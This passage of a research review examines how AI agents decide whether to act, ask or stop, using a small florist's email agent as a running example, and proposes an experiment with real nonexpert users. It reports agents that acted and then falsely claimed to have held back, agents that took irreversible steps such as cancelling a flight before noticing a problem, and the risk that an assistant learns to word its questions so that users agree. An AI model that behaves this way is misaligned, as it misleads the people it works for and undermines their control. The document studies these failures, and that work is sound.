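To show how misleading a single score can be, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that searches a scenario for certain words. The rule's decisions matched the students' on 69.1% of the scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. A vendor could therefore report good agreement with people for an agent that doesn't take into account whether a deletion is permanent.

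The wording of a decision can also affect whether a model acts. Pochampally gave each model the same decisions in five formats that should have been equivalent. Changing the format shifted how often Claude Opus 4.8 acted by at most 4.2 percentage points, but the shift for GPT-OSS-20B was as large as 52.5 points.

All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work than when they judged a proposed action. In this further test, they received 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and the option to ask a question at any time. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 32.5% to 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. For example, the models no longer saw a proposed action, and the tasks didn't mention permission.

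If the florist asks her assistant, "Would you check with me before you refund anyone?", a yes is therefore weak evidence that it will. Sending it a made-up refund demand and seeing what it does would be a better test.

### Following a rule once it exists

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for settling choices in advance. Pochampally gave three of the models written rules that decided each case. Their balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on cases where they should act and their accuracy on cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. They made six errors, all of them unnecessary questions. All three models also decided correctly at each of 17 points taken from simulated customer service tasks with working tools.

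So these models can follow a rule about when to ask, even though they often guess badly without one. If the florist has told the agent to hold every message that mentions a refund, it only has to recognise those messages and doesn't have to work out how she feels about refunds. The answer she gives in half a minute before leaving may therefore improve her agent's behaviour more than a somewhat better model would.

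The florist still needs software to enforce the rules that matter most, because this result has limits. The three models made 204 correct customer service decisions in a row. Even if those decisions had been independent, that would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or roughly four mistakes in a week of 40 replies a day. The uncertainty is greater because the decisions were repetitions of the same 17. The tests were also short, so the rule was always recent, whereas Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction that was far back in a long session. And somebody had written the test rules to cover every case, which "never promise refunds" doesn't do.

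### Stopping when something goes wrong

Most of these tests begin with an incomplete request, but the florist's agent may also encounter a problem halfway through a clear one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested both situations with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. Each pair has one version that the agent should complete and another with a single change that means it should refuse or ask. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

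The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped. Being good at the work didn't make a model better at stopping. The models were also about equally likely to stop whether the task would change something or only produce a report.

Three of the eight kinds of problem appear only after the agent has started: a tool fails, two sources disagree, or a new risk emerges. Disagreeing sources were the hardest of the eight, with an average of 28% of pairs correct. In one example, a file's details give its date as 2024, but the official register gives 2025. The florist's two price lists would be a similar problem. In 74% of the failures in these three kinds, the agent had already received the result that should have made it stop.

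Stopping too late can be as bad as not stopping. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that her instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have stopped, they acted and then claimed to have held back. In another 17.8%, they held back but didn't clearly refuse or ask. The florist would then think everything was fine while a customer waited for an answer.

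*AGENTABSTAIN* covers more of failure handling than the other tests, but Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally good, and an agent doesn't have to decide whether to retry, whom to tell, or what to tell a waiting customer. The florist has to make those choices at setup.

### Users who already know the answer

The tests also leave out the florist's main difficulty, which is that she may not know what to answer. The table shows who responds to the agent in each test.

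| Test | Who answers the agent's questions | Tasks | Setup choices it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | A model that knows what the user meant | Questions about tables and texts | None |
| CLARITI | A model with the full report | Coding | None |
| *Ambig-SWE* | A model with the full report | Coding | None |
| *LHAW* | A model with the full instructions | Office work, coding and other tool use | None |
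| UnderSpecBench | Nobody | Software maintenance | When to act without asking |
| *DelegationBench* | A fixed "yes" | Files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code | When to act without asking |
| *AGENTABSTAIN* | Nobody | Simulated everyday and office services | Part of failure handling |

A user who gives wrong answers can change what an agent learns. Li, Wu and Meng replaced the simulated user in CIGAsk's training with a much smaller model. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the smaller model's answer matched the user's intention only once. The resulting agent asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% for the agent trained with the original simulated user.

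Asking less is reasonable if the answers are mostly wrong, but CIGAsk's model could only ask or answer. When the florist seems confused, an assistant setting up an agent can do better by explaining the consequences, showing her an example, or keeping to drafts.

Even where real users know what they want, simulated users are a poor substitute. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. An agent that asks too little would probably look better with simulated users than with real ones, because simulated users supply much of what it should have asked for.

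An agent's score also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The study also compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the match was worst for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An assistant tuned on simulated users could therefore serve some florists worse than others, and a test with simulated users wouldn't reveal the difference.

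Current checks on user simulators miss important faults, so better ones would help. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) used 442,516 real sessions to examine three sets of tests for simulated users. None detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranking.

Developers could build a simulated nonexpert who misreads permissions, says yes when she is busy and sometimes has no view. They could base her error rates on the experiments on permission prompts. This would be an inexpensive way to find assistants that accept every answer at face value, but it couldn't show how many real florists behave like the simulated user.

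Training on real people's answers is risky because the wording of a question might change the answer. A florist might form her preference while answering, whereas a simulated user with a fixed intention will give the same answer however the question is worded. If the training rewards answers that let the agent finish more work, the assistant could learn to word its questions so that the florist says yes. It would be safer to reward the assistant according to how she judges the agent's actions after she has seen the results.

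### An experiment with real nonexperts

No published experiment seems to have had an assistant question real nonexperts about access, autonomy and failure handling, and then checked whether the resulting setup suited them. The closest is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people without a software background set rules for a simulated day. But they chose from fixed options in four categories, with no conversation that could uncover anything those options missed.

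Pochampally and colleagues studied students who used a real agent, but selected those with enough technical knowledge to work with it. The women Feng and colleagues interviewed discussed settings with their agents, but nobody compared this with another way of choosing settings. One woman asked for changes after her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. People may discover some of their limits only when an agent crosses them, so researchers should ask participants for their views after they have used the agent as well as at setup.

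Researchers could recruit people who run or work in small businesses and have never set up an agent. Each person would get an invented mailbox suited to their trade and, at random, one of four setups:

- the vendor's usual settings, with no questions
- cautious settings, such as drafts only, with no questions
- an open conversation with a capable model about how the agent should work
- a conversation with the same model, which also has a checklist and an obstacle analysis, asks only about the choices that matter most, and shows the final settings in plain words

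The same agent would then handle the same simulated week for everyone, with software enforcing each person's settings. Most messages would be routine. Others would test the setup: a refund demand at midnight, two conflicting price lists, a courier asking for an address, and an urgent order while the user can't be reached. On Wednesday, the agent would lose its connection to the calendar.

The second group is essential because if cautious settings alone work as well as the guided conversation, the questions aren't worth people's time. Comparing the last two groups would show whether a capable model still needs a checklist when it talks to real people about an agent.

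The researchers would have no existing record of what each person wants to check the agent against, so they would show participants what the agent did and what followed, and ask whether they would have wanted it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened, so the researchers should ask about both. Independent reviewers could mark clear harm to others, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, because a participant might not mind it. Asking some of the same questions a week later would show how stable participants' judgements are. If those judgements often change, no setup conversation could predict them very well.

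The main results would be the number of unwanted actions and the amount of useful work left undone, since an agent that does nothing would take no unwanted actions. The researchers should also record how long setup took and whether anyone learned of the lost connection. Before the simulated week begins, each person could predict what the agent will do with six new messages. Someone who accepted good settings without understanding them would predict poorly and might be unable to correct the settings later.

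Suppose the share of unwanted actions has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, each group would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/10)² = 98 people

Comparing the guided conversation with all three other setups requires a stricter test, which raises the required sample to about 130 people per group, or roughly 520 in total. The researchers should also count everyone who gives up during setup, since those who stay may be unusually patient.

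Because a simulated week involves no real customers, some participants could then give the agent read-only access to their own mail. For each message, the agent would record the reply it would have sent under the participant's settings, while the participant answered as usual. The researchers could compare the two replies without exposing customers to the agent's mistakes.
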